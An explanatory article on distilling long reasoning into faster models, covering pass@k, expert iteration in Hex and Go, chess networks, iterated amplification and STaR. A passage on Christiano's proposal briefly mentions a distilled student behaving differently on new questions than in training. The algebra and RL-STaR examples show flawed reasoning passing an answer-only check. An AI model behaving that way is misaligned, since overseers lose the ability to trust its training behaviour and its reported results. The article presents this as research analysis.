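# Distilling long reasoning into faster models, and whether repeated rounds keep raising ability

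## What does it mean to distill slow reasoning into a fast model?

A language model can answer a question immediately, or it can first write out pages of working, or try the question dozens of times and keep an attempt that passes a check. The slower methods usually give better answers and always use more compute. Distilling slow reasoning into a fast model means training a model on the output of a slower method, so that it comes close to the same quality with less compute. The trained model can then use the slower methods itself to produce training data for another round. Researchers agree that one round helps, but disagree about how long further rounds keep helping and whether they can take a model past the level of the human writing it first learned from.

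### From next-token prediction to reasoning

Language models read and write text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The model writes one token at a time. Its network uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a sampling procedure then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, and most of the methods in this field use this variation.

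The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that each actual next token becomes more probable. In symbols, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{t+1} \mid y_{\le t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the text. A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a purely pretrained model, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave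 the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further with the same loss, but on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, another kind of further training, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the update makes high-reward answers more probable. Where a program can check the result, the reward can be 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lambert lists this variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest part of the training that follows pretraining. It requires a way to check the answer but no worked solution from a human.

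A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrate its effect with a piece of school algebra:

$$\frac{(x^2-1)(x+1)}{x^3-x} - \frac{1}{x} \quad \text{at } x = \pi.$$

The fraction simplifies to $(x+1)/x$, so $\pi$ drops out and the whole expression equals 1. GPT-4o and Claude, strong models of the time, never got this right when they answered directly. When told to think step by step, a model factorises, cancels and arrives at 1. Xiang and colleagues favour the explanation that the network does a limited amount of computation for each token, and a hard answer may need more than one token allows. Writing out the steps gives the network more computation, and each written step becomes input for the next.

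The extra tokens slow the response and cost money. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though they don't appear in the answer, so a short reply can be expensive.

### Verifiers and success rates

Amplification means getting better results from a given model by using more computation at answer time. The extra computation can go to longer traces, more samples, search through partial solutions, or checking. Most forms depend on a verifier, which checks whether an output is correct. The verifier can be the known answer for a sum, a set of unit tests for a program, or a proof checker for a formal proof. If none of these is available, it may be another model, which can be wrong.

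Two numbers describe how often a model succeeds. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The standard way of estimating them comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each problem, draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

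then average over problems. The fraction is the share of $k$-sized subsets that contain no correct sample. Say a model makes eight attempts at one problem and three are right. Pass@1 is 3/8, or 0.375. Of the 28 possible pairs, 10 consist of two wrong attempts, so pass@2 is about 0.64. Of the 70 possible foursomes only 5 are all wrong, so pass@4 is about 0.93. A tempting shortcut puts the observed rate into $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives 0.85 for four attempts. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

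An average pass@1 can hide large differences between models. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. The first has an even chance on every problem, while the second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Given ten attempts, the first reaches 99.9 per cent and the second stays at 50. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) notes that a benchmark's pass@k averages many separate curves, one for each problem, which is why larger values of $k$ can reveal differences between models.

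A user also needs a way to pick out the correct attempt to benefit from a high pass@k. Chen and colleagues describe the metric as the best of $k$ samples chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. Their code-writing model Codex-S solved 37.7 per cent of 164 programming problems with a single sample, and 77.5 per cent with 100 samples and the unit tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the sample to which the model had given the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5 per cent, so choosing without the tests achieved only about a sixth of the gain.

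Sampling several answers and taking the most common one can improve accuracy without a verifier. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and applied this method to 64 samples. An early checkpoint, trained with 15 per cent of the compute, then beat the single answers of the fully trained model. An oracle, which picks a correct answer whenever the samples contain one, did far better than voting. With the final checkpoint, single answers were right about 40 per cent of the time, while the oracle's score on 64 samples (pass@64) was close to 85 per cent. Distillation tries to close some of that gap by training the model to give better single answers.

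### One round of the loop

In distillation a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which is a slower or larger system. The usual arrangement for reasoning, as *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it, has a large model write traces and answers for a set of prompts and a smaller model train on them. But the teacher can also be the student itself with more time to work. That turns a single transfer into an amplify-then-distill loop:

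$$M_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distill}(\mathrm{Amplify}(M_n)).$$

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a paper from AI safety research, gave one early statement of the idea for question answering. In its scheme, a human expert breaks a question into subquestions, passes them to copies of the current model and combines the replies. The model then trains to predict the combined answer. The amplified system should always be "modestly smarter" than the model alone, so the training target changes as the model improves. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the method as repeatedly training the model, $M$, to imitate the amplified system, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. The scheme has no external check on the answers, since the human's way of combining replies defines what counts as good. Training loops for mathematics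 and code mostly use a verifier instead, which brings them closer to expert iteration, the method board-game programs had already used to learn from their own search.

The algebra problem above can illustrate a full round, with invented counts but real arithmetic. $M_0$ samples eight solutions, and the verifier, which has only the reference answer 1, accepts three of them. Of the five failures, two lose the $x$ in the denominator and get $\pi + 1 - 1/\pi$, about 3.82. Two more flip the last sign and get $1 + 2/\pi$, about 1.64, and one hits the token limit before reaching an answer. Two of the three accepted solutions factorise and cancel properly. The third substitutes 2 for $\pi$ and computes $9/6 - 1/2 = 1$. This doesn't prove that the answer is 1 for $\pi$, but the solution passes because the verifier checks only the final number.

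That was the amplification step. For distillation, the developers discard the five failures and fine-tune $M_0$ on the three accepted solutions, including the question, trace and answer, with the same next-token loss as before. This is the simplest form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Each update makes the tokens of the accepted traces more probable, including both the correct cancellation where $M_0$ tended to make a mistake and the bogus substitution.

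Reinforcement learning would also use the failed attempts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a group-based method that subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With three rewards of one and five of zero, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct trace therefore gets a weight of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, so training pushes the model towards the correct traces and away from the wrong ones.

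The new model, $M_1$, now makes a new attempt. It should face a different problem, because success on the old one might be mere recall. Take

$$\frac{(x^2-4)(x+2)}{x^3-4x} - \frac{1}{x} \quad \text{at } x = 5,$$

which equals 1.2. If the fine-tuning strengthened factorising, $M_1$ reduces the expression to $(x+2)/x - 1/x$ and gets it right, perhaps five times in eight where $M_0$ would have managed three. If it strengthened the substitution trick, $M_1$ fails, since the expression has no value at $x=2$ and equals 1.25 at $x=4$. (Three traces on one problem would barely move a real model, of course. Actual runs collect traces over thousands of problems.)

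The second round starts from $M_1$, which can produce correct traces for harder problems more often. Suppose $M_0$ solves a problem 5 per cent of the time. A batch of eight samples then contains at least one correct trace only about a third of the time. If $M_1$ solves the same problem 15 per cent of the time, nearly three batches in four contain one. Each round can therefore collect solutions that the previous round mostly missed, which is why repeated rounds are hoped to keep raising ability. A problem with a success rate of zero yields no correct traces to train on, however many rounds are run.

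Sampling is one possible amplifier. *LoOPSD* (2026) uses another, running some of the model's layers more than once, which also makes the model slower. It searches the current model for a stretch of layers worth repeating, trains a student without the repetition to learn from the looped version, and then starts the search again from that student. The process ends when no further loop proves useful in validation, or after a preset number of rounds.

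### Two meanings of "faster"

Developers may call a model faster because it is smaller, and so does less arithmetic for each token, or because it writes fewer tokens. Feng, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Models*, treat these as separate lines of research, "smaller" and "shorter". They add a third, speeding up decoding, which doesn't require a student model.

The computation an ordinary network needs to produce an answer is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it writes. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter teacher writes 8,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter student that writes the same number uses about a tenth of the computation, and so does the original teacher if it learns to answer in 800 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter student that answers in 800 tokens uses about a hundredth.

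A smaller model does not necessarily reason more briefly. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* observes that students trained on long traces can pick up the teacher's habit of writing long, unnecessary ones. The small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on traces from its large reasoning model R1 still reason at length. In the algebra loop, $M_1$ has exactly as many parameters as $M_0$ and writes traces of about the same length. But if it succeeds on the first attempt, it does not need the other seven, so it uses fewer tokens per solved problem.

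### The imitation level and three separate claims

The imitation level is the performance a model reaches by copying its original human-written data, before any loop begins. On hard problems, this is probably well below human performance. Xiang and colleagues explain why with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, which concerns a line that rotates about one point after another. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced theory, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools such as convex hulls, which didn't work. The solution is widely available online, but accounts of the failed approaches are very scarce. Because people published what they found and left out the search, a model trained on the published text gets little practice in searching. Such a model could improve well beyond its imitation level and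 still be worse than the people who wrote the text.

This is one reason to separate three claims that discussions of these loops often confuse. The first is that the student approaches its teacher, so that $M_1$ answering quickly does nearly as well as $M_0$ with amplification. The second is that the next teacher is better than the last, so that amplified $M_1$ beats amplified $M_0$ on the same budget. The third and most ambitious is that the sequence passes human performance, which only a comparison with people on the same tasks can establish.

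A small 2024 experiment called TS-LLM, whose results Xiang and colleagues reprint, has numbers for the first two. It tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using tree search as the amplifier and a second network, the value model, to score partial solutions. The starting model solved 41.4 per cent of the problems directly and 51.9 per cent with search. After a round of training it solved 47.9 per cent directly, so the student closed 6.5 points of the 10.5-point gap with its teacher, the starting model with search. Adding search to the new model raised its score to 56.5 per cent, so the next teacher is also better. About half of the improvement with search came from retraining the value model, since the new model with the old value model reached only 54.1 per cent. These results don't bear on human performance, because an educated adult can solve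 nearly all of these problems.

The first claim can hold while the second fails. Let $M_0$ have a pass@1 of 0.40 and a pass@8 of 0.90, and let training lift pass@1 to 0.85 while pass@8 stays put. The student has almost caught its teacher, but eight samples from the new model solve no larger share of the problems than eight from the old. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, builds a test on this distinction. It takes the original model's pass@k at a large $k$ as the boundary of what that model could already reach. Steady gains that stay under the boundary bring out existing ability. Gains that accelerate from round to round, or that break through the boundary, count as "compounding". (Strozzi's word for the lesser outcome is "amplification", a different use from the one here, where it means extra computation at answer time.)

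Strozzi also warns about loops that use a stronger model as a teacher or judge. An outside teacher limits what the student can learn to what the teacher already knows, and makes it impossible to tell whether the loop produced the gain. If a small model improves greatly when trained on a large model's traces, that is good evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't test the other two.

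## Where did the idea of training on the results of search come from?

Two groups independently developed the method of training on the results of search in 2017, one working on the connection game Hex and the other on Go. In board games, each round produced a stronger teacher, and the teachers eventually surpassed the best human players. Researchers now hope that repeated rounds will do the same for reasoning.

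Game programs had relied on search for decades. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the basic design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, in which a search function looks ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches. Classical programs examined every move. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples moves instead, mostly along lines that have gone well so far. It brought Go programs to strong amateur level. They stayed there until DeepMind's AlphaGo combined it with neural networks and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

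Training a network to copy a search was not new either. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) write in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* that Guo and colleagues had trained a network on 800,000 moves from a tree search playing Atari games, but the network still played much worse than the search. The search never used the network, so the process ended once the network was trained. Anthony and colleagues used the trained network in the search and repeated the process, which they named expert iteration.

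### Expert iteration in Hex

The method needs an apprentice and an expert. The apprentice is a neural network that looks at a position once and assigns a probability to each legal move. The expert is a tree search, which takes far longer and plays better. One round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, and the program takes positions from these games.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how strongly it favours each move.
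3. A new apprentice trains to predict those records from the position alone.
4. The program rebuilds the expert, using the new apprentice to guide its search.

Step 2 is amplification and step 3 is distillation. The positions come from the apprentice's own games because an imperfect copy soon reaches positions its teacher would have avoided, and it needs training targets for those positions too.

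Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 Hex board, on which one player tries to join the north and south edges with stones and the other tries to join east and west. Their first expert was a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games for each move. A simulation starts at the current position $s$ and repeatedly picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}.$$

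Here $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times simulations have tried the move, $r(s,a)$ is the sum of the results that followed, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the search has hardly tried. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, it plays random moves to the end of the game and adds the result to the totals along its path. After the simulations, the search plays the move with the most visits.

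The apprentice could learn to predict only this chosen move, $a^*$, or the whole distribution of visits. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{move}} = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s), \qquad L_{\text{visits}} = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is the apprentice's probability. Suppose the search gives 4,900 visits to move A, 4,800 to B and 300 to C. One apprentice puts 90 per cent on B and 5 per cent on each of the others, while another puts 90 per cent on C and 5 per cent on A and B. The chosen-move loss is 3.00 for both, because both give A the same 5 per cent. The visit-count loss is 1.61 for the apprentice that prefers B, which is nearly as good as A, and 2.91 for the one that prefers C, which is probably a blunder. Training on visit counts therefore pushes the network to be accurate where the choice matters most.

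With the same 100,000 training positions, the two kinds of network predicted the search's chosen move about equally often, but the one trained on visit counts was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13. (Elo is a rating scale for players, on which a 50-point lead means winning about 57 per cent of games.) Visit counts also help inside the loop, because the next search will use the network's probabilities for every move, including those the current expert did not choose.

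Training on three more batches of 100,000 positions, sampled from the apprentice's own play, added 120 Elo points. The resulting network won 87 of 162 games (54 per cent) against the search it had copied. That margin is too small to show that the network was better, but it matched a search that used 10,000 simulations while evaluating each position only once.

Anthony and colleagues then rebuilt the expert by adding a bonus to the search formula:

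$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a) + w\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}.$$

The bonus is large at first and shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search starts with the apprentice's suggestions but can depart from them. With this guidance, it won 97 per cent of games against plain search. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, so a fair comparison is plain search with twice as many simulations, which won only 56 per cent of games against plain search with the original number. Guidance was worth about 600 Elo points, and doubling the simulations was worth about 40.

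### Two limits on each round

Progress in a round depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice approaches that expert. Anthony and colleagues describe the expert's lead as an upper bound on what the new apprentice can gain. In the Atari work, the lead was large, but the network closed too little of the gap. In Hex, the apprentice caught up with plain search, so copying that search for longer could add little, and further progress required the guided search. The TS-LLM experiment on grade-school mathematics falls between these two cases, since its student closed only part of the gap.

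A bigger search improves more on the network's own choice of move, but each training example takes more compute. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes this trade-off for people with little computing power. Small searches that mostly repeat the network's top-ranked move produce many positions with little to learn from, while very deep searches produce good targets but too few to train on.

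Over repeated rounds in Hex, the apprentice improved consistently and outperformed a network trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method that does not learn from search. The strongest run also trained the network to estimate who would win, and generated about 7.4 million more expert moves. By then, apprentices playing without search comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training. Using 10,000 simulations per move, the final expert won 75.3 per cent of games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when MoHex used the same number, and 59.3 per cent when MoHex used ten times as many. A newer MoHex, about 250 points stronger on a larger board, was not available for the test. The expert and apprentice training curves had not levelled off.

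### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's version used about 100,000 times as much computation in training, by Anthony and colleagues' estimate. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a single network takes a Go position and outputs move probabilities $p$ and a prediction $v$ of the winner. In each self-play position, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations, using $p$ to choose which moves to explore and $v$ in place of random play to the end. Its visit counts become a set of improved move probabilities, $\pi$. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training minimises

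$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The network thus learns its moves from the search and its judgement of positions from who actually won. Each new version also had to win more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the best version so far before it could generate training games, so the program checked that its next teacher was better.

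Starting from random weights, the program trained for three days and then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues also trained the same network architecture on human games. The human-trained network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, getting 60.4 per cent right on one collection of games. The self-taught program overtook it in strength within 24 hours.

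A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games, reached a rating of 5,185. The loop clearly passed human performance in Go, though the comparison with people is indirect. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program rated 4,858 that had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. *truth from zero* (2017), a post on a computer-science blog, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players.

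When the network played its most probable move without searching, its rating was 3,055, hundreds of points below the blog's estimate for the best humans. That was close to the 3,144 of an earlier AlphaGo that searched with 176 graphics processors, so training had moved a great deal of playing strength into the weights. Search still added 2,130 points. If the Elo formula holds for so large a gap, the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the same network with search.

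### What stayed in the search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in chess networks. They tested AlphaZero, which extended the AlphaGo Zero method to chess, and Leela Chess Zero, an open project built on the same approach. Ratings in the table can be compared within a game but not between games.

| Program | Network alone | With search | Difference |
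|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

Ruoss and colleagues tried to distil Stockfish, a conventional engine, in a single round by training a 270-million-parameter network on 15 billion of its move evaluations. The network was rated 2,299 against Stockfish's 2,711, and they concluded that perfect distillation was "still beyond reach". It was rated 2,895 in fast online games against humans, but that is a separate rating pool with much higher numbers. On the same site, a program using only Leela's move probabilities has been rated above 2,600. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) places that level clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs.

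Without search, the network seems to fall short largely in long calculations. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested a newer Leela network, trained on visit counts, on positions with a forced checkmate. Without search it solved 99.9 per cent of mates in one move but only 58.0 per cent of mates in five. When it failed a puzzle, it ranked the right move second 71 per cent of the time.

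Miłosz and colleagues suggest another cause. Visit counts describe what a player with search would explore, and the training games come from such players. A network without search needs moves that suit its own weaker follow-up play, so they trained the network further by having it play itself without search. Their best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points, which is small beside the hundreds that search adds, though the extra training lasted only about 2,000 steps.

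In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network learns from help given to its search. During training, they gave the search hints about forced defensive moves in Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, and removed the hints for testing. Both the hinted and the unhinted programs still ran a short search. Training with hints raised correct defences from 0.6 to 33.8 per cent in Go and from 13.8 to 26.3 per cent in Gomoku. Turning the hints back on gave nearly 100 per cent, as their design guaranteed. Training had therefore produced about a third of the improvement possible with the hints on in Go, and a seventh in Gomoku. The benefit was only 1.3 percentage points on unfamiliar board patterns, compared with 17.3 on familiar ones. These were small programs trained for 40 rounds, so the fractions may not hold for larger ones.

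### Christiano's proposal

The day after Google DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using the same loop for tasks that have no score. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes the fast network as the part to improve, and tree search as one way to get better decisions by calling the network many times. Another way is for a human to divide a question among copies of the model, as in the 2018 question-answering scheme. The general method became known as iterated distillation and amplification.

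Suppose the first model imitates a person well on short tasks. It is no more capable than that person, but it runs faster and in many copies, which the person can manage as a team. After one round of training, each copy has roughly the ability of the whole previous team. If each answer draws on ten copies, three rounds approximate a tree with 1,000 copies at the bottom, so the result might exceed the human who supervises it. Christiano and colleagues point out that the teamwork can be very inefficient and still work, since ten copies that do 10 per cent better than one give the next model something to learn from. The method works only if the task can be divided.

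Their 2018 experiments tested the scheme on five small algorithmic tasks, with a fixed program in place of the human. One task gives the model a rule that shuffles 64 items and asks where an item ends up after many applications. To find the result of applying the rule $2k$ times, the program asks the model for the result of $k$ applications, then asks for $k$ more from there:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x)).$$

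A model that can handle two applications can thus provide the answers for four, and after training on those, for eight. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. But errors can build up, because a combined answer is right only if its parts are. If each of two independent steps is right 95 per cent of the time, the combined answer is right about 90 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can divide up real-world problems in this way.

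Christiano wanted the method to produce models that were safe as well as capable. Here, a model is aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. A model that closely imitates a trustworthy person might be aligned but could do little that the person cannot, while a model trained hard on a numerical reward might become very capable at the wrong thing. The proposal is meant to avoid this choice by starting with an aligned model and keeping it aligned in every round. Both halves of the loop must therefore preserve alignment. A group of well-meaning copies could still carry out a harmful plan if each sees only its own subquestion, and a student can match its teacher's answers in training yet behave differently on new questions. In the 2019 LessWrong forum discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a commenter called Ofer argued that making distillation safe looked like the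 hardest part. Later experiments have found students acquiring traits from their teachers that nobody meant to pass on.

### What games provide and reasoning lacks

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it was given the exact rules of Go. According to Silver and colleagues, the rules supplied every legal move in a position, the position that follows each move, and the score at the end. A search can therefore look ahead without making mistakes about what the rules allow. An ordinary argument has no complete list of possible next steps, and no program can reliably compute where each one leads. Formal mathematics is closer to Go because a proof checker enforces exact rules, and AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system, took advantage of this.

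Self-play also produces unlimited practice at a suitable level, because the opponent improves along with the player. A reasoning model, by contrast, needs a source of new questions and a way to check the answers. STaR, an early reasoning loop for language models, used questions with known answers, but faulty reasoning can still produce a correct answer, as the substitution trick in the algebra example did.

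Every finished game of Hex has a winner. In the LessWrong discussion, Charlie Steiner noted that the same is true of a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, which keeps the predictions tied to reality. Christiano agreed that this made AlphaGo Zero "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general. Because every game has a winner, the Go program could also start from random play, where it still won half its games against itself. Random text almost never contains a correct solution to a mathematics problem, so training loops for reasoning start with a model that has already learned from human writing.

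## How does a model learn from its own correct reasoning?

A model can learn from its own reasoning by training on its solutions that reach a known answer. The known answer provides the feedback that the winner of each game provided in Hex and Go. Worked solutions are expensive to collect, but this method mostly needs only final answers, which are fairly common. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this method into a loop for language models. Later versions mostly differ in how many solutions they sample and how they choose which to keep.

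### The STaR algorithm

STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. It starts with a pretrained model $M$, a set of problems with answers but no reasoning, and a handful of examples (ten, say) that do include reasoning. The examples go into the prompt ahead of each problem so that the model writes a trace in the same style, a technique known as few-shot prompting. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Copy the original model: $M_0 = M$.
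2. In round $n$, have $M_{n-1}$ write a trace and an answer for every problem.
3. Have it do so again with the correct answer shown in the prompt as a hint.
4. From step 2, keep the traces whose answer matches the key.
5. For problems that $M_{n-1}$ got wrong in step 2, keep the hinted traces that end in the right answer, and delete the hint from the stored prompt.
6. Fine-tune the original model $M$ on everything kept, call the result $M_n$, and go back to step 2. Stop when accuracy no longer improves.

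Steps 3 and 5 are called rationalization. For example, one question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the choices are a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market. If the model picks the fruit market, it gets a second try with the grocery cart marked as correct, and only has to explain why groceries would be in a cart at that point. The stored example leaves out this hint, so the next model trains as if the previous one had found the answer unaided. Rationalization therefore supplies reasoning traces for problems that the model would otherwise never learn from.

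Step 6 goes back to $M$ each time, which Zelikman and colleagues did to avoid overfitting. The weights of $M_{n-1}$ are discarded, so what that model learned reaches the next one only through the traces it generated.

### Filtering as a policy gradient

Discarding wrong answers and imitating the rest looks like a crude recipe, but it approximates a standard reinforcement-learning update. Take a problem $x$ with correct answer $y^*$. With a reward of 1 or 0, the model's expected reward is its chance of success,

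$$J = \sum_{r,\,y} p(r, y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[y = y^*],$$

where $r$ is the trace and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{(r,y)\sim p}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]\;\nabla \log p(r, y \mid x)\,\big].$$

This is the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected reward fastest. Averaging the bracketed term over sampled traces estimates this gradient. Traces with wrong answers contribute zero, and each trace with a right answer contributes $\nabla \log p(r,y \mid x)$, the same update that supervised fine-tuning would make on that trace.

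STaR departs from the formula in two ways. It always picks the model's most probable next token instead of sampling at random, which makes the estimate less noisy but may miss other ways of reasoning. It also trains for many steps on one batch of traces, although the formula is exact only for the model that generated them.

Some reinforcement-learning methods also push the model away from failed attempts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why leaving failures out is more stable. Training on correct traces has a natural end because their log-probability cannot rise above zero. The log-probability of wrong traces can fall without limit, so continued training on old failures can wreck the model.

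### What STaR achieved

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five answer options) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems).

| GPT-J, per cent correct | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, answer only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Few-shot, with traces | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
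| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the model nearly matched the 73.0 per cent scored by GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger and was fine-tuned on answers. People score 89 per cent. On GSM8K, the model still failed nine in ten problems despite a large relative gain. Even in training, it found usable reasoning traces for only 28.7 per cent of the problems, and hints accounted for 0.5 percentage points of that.

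Rationalization helped much more with addition. GPT-J got under 1 per cent of two-digit sums right at first, and 32 per cent after one round with hints. After 16 rounds it got 89.5 per cent of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained on 10,000 sums that showed no working. Without hints, the model learned in stages, generally doing badly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter.

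The filter is weakest on questions that are easy to guess. Random guessing gets a fifth of CommonsenseQA questions right, so many poor traces pass. Some only assert that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it. Still, when 20 crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, they were 30 per cent more likely to prefer the later explanation to the earlier one. They were also 74 per cent more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human-written ones, which Zelikman and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people, not to human-level reasoning by the model.

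### When the loop can start

The same method failed with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on addition. The model must do better than chance before the first round, or the filter will have nothing useful to select.

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, worked out what "better than chance" has to mean when reasoning takes several steps. Their simplest case has two steps with two options each, and two wrong steps cancel out to give the right answer. If the model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, it gets both right in 36 per cent of attempts and both wrong in 16 per cent, so 52 per cent of its answers are right. The filter keeps only the traces with right answers, and $0.36/0.52$, or 69 per cent, of those have correct steps. A new model that matches those traces exactly gets each step right 69 per cent of the time. Later rounds raise this to 84, 96 and 99.8 per cent,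 so traces with wrong steps become rarer, though some still pass the filter in every round.

For longer chains, Chang and colleagues prove that this works if the model beats random guessing on all steps, or all but one. If it is at chance on two steps, their equations predict no progress. They trained small models, including a GPT-2 with its weights reset, on toy tasks built to fit the theory. With two steps at chance, accuracy rose somewhat because the networks amplified whatever was most common in their training data, but it never came near its maximum.

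The proof assumes that no wrong step is more likely than the right one. Real models can make one particular mistake more often than they take the right step, and then each round of training makes the reasoning worse even as the score climbs towards 100 per cent. If each step is right only 40 per cent of the time, 52 per cent of the answers are still correct, but only 31 per cent of the surviving traces are sound, falling to 16 per cent after another round. The substitution trick in the algebra example could spread in this way if it happened to give the right answer on every training problem.

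### Many solutions to one problem

STaR collects at most one trace per problem in a round. Zelikman and colleagues found that drawing more samples at a higher temperature (a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random) instead of using hints made results worse. More correct answers came with incorrect reasoning, and the working for addition problems became meaningless.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, made the idea work, probably because they started with stronger models, versions of Meta's Llama already trained on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each model wrote 100 solutions to every training problem. A program removed those with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The researchers then trained the original pretrained model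 on the remaining solutions and the human ones. This single-round method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

In one of the problems, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. The model may work out the pay per minute and multiply by 50, convert 50 minutes to 0.8333 of an hour and multiply by 12, or write $12 \times 50/60$ in one step. All three give $10, and each counts as a separate path.

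The number of different paths in the training set seemed to matter more than its total size. Removing duplicates cut the set from about 400,000 solutions to about 47,000, and three of the four models tested did better on the smaller set. But new paths soon become scarce. For the smallest model, going from 3 samples per problem to 100 raised the average number of distinct paths only from 1.44 to 5.25.

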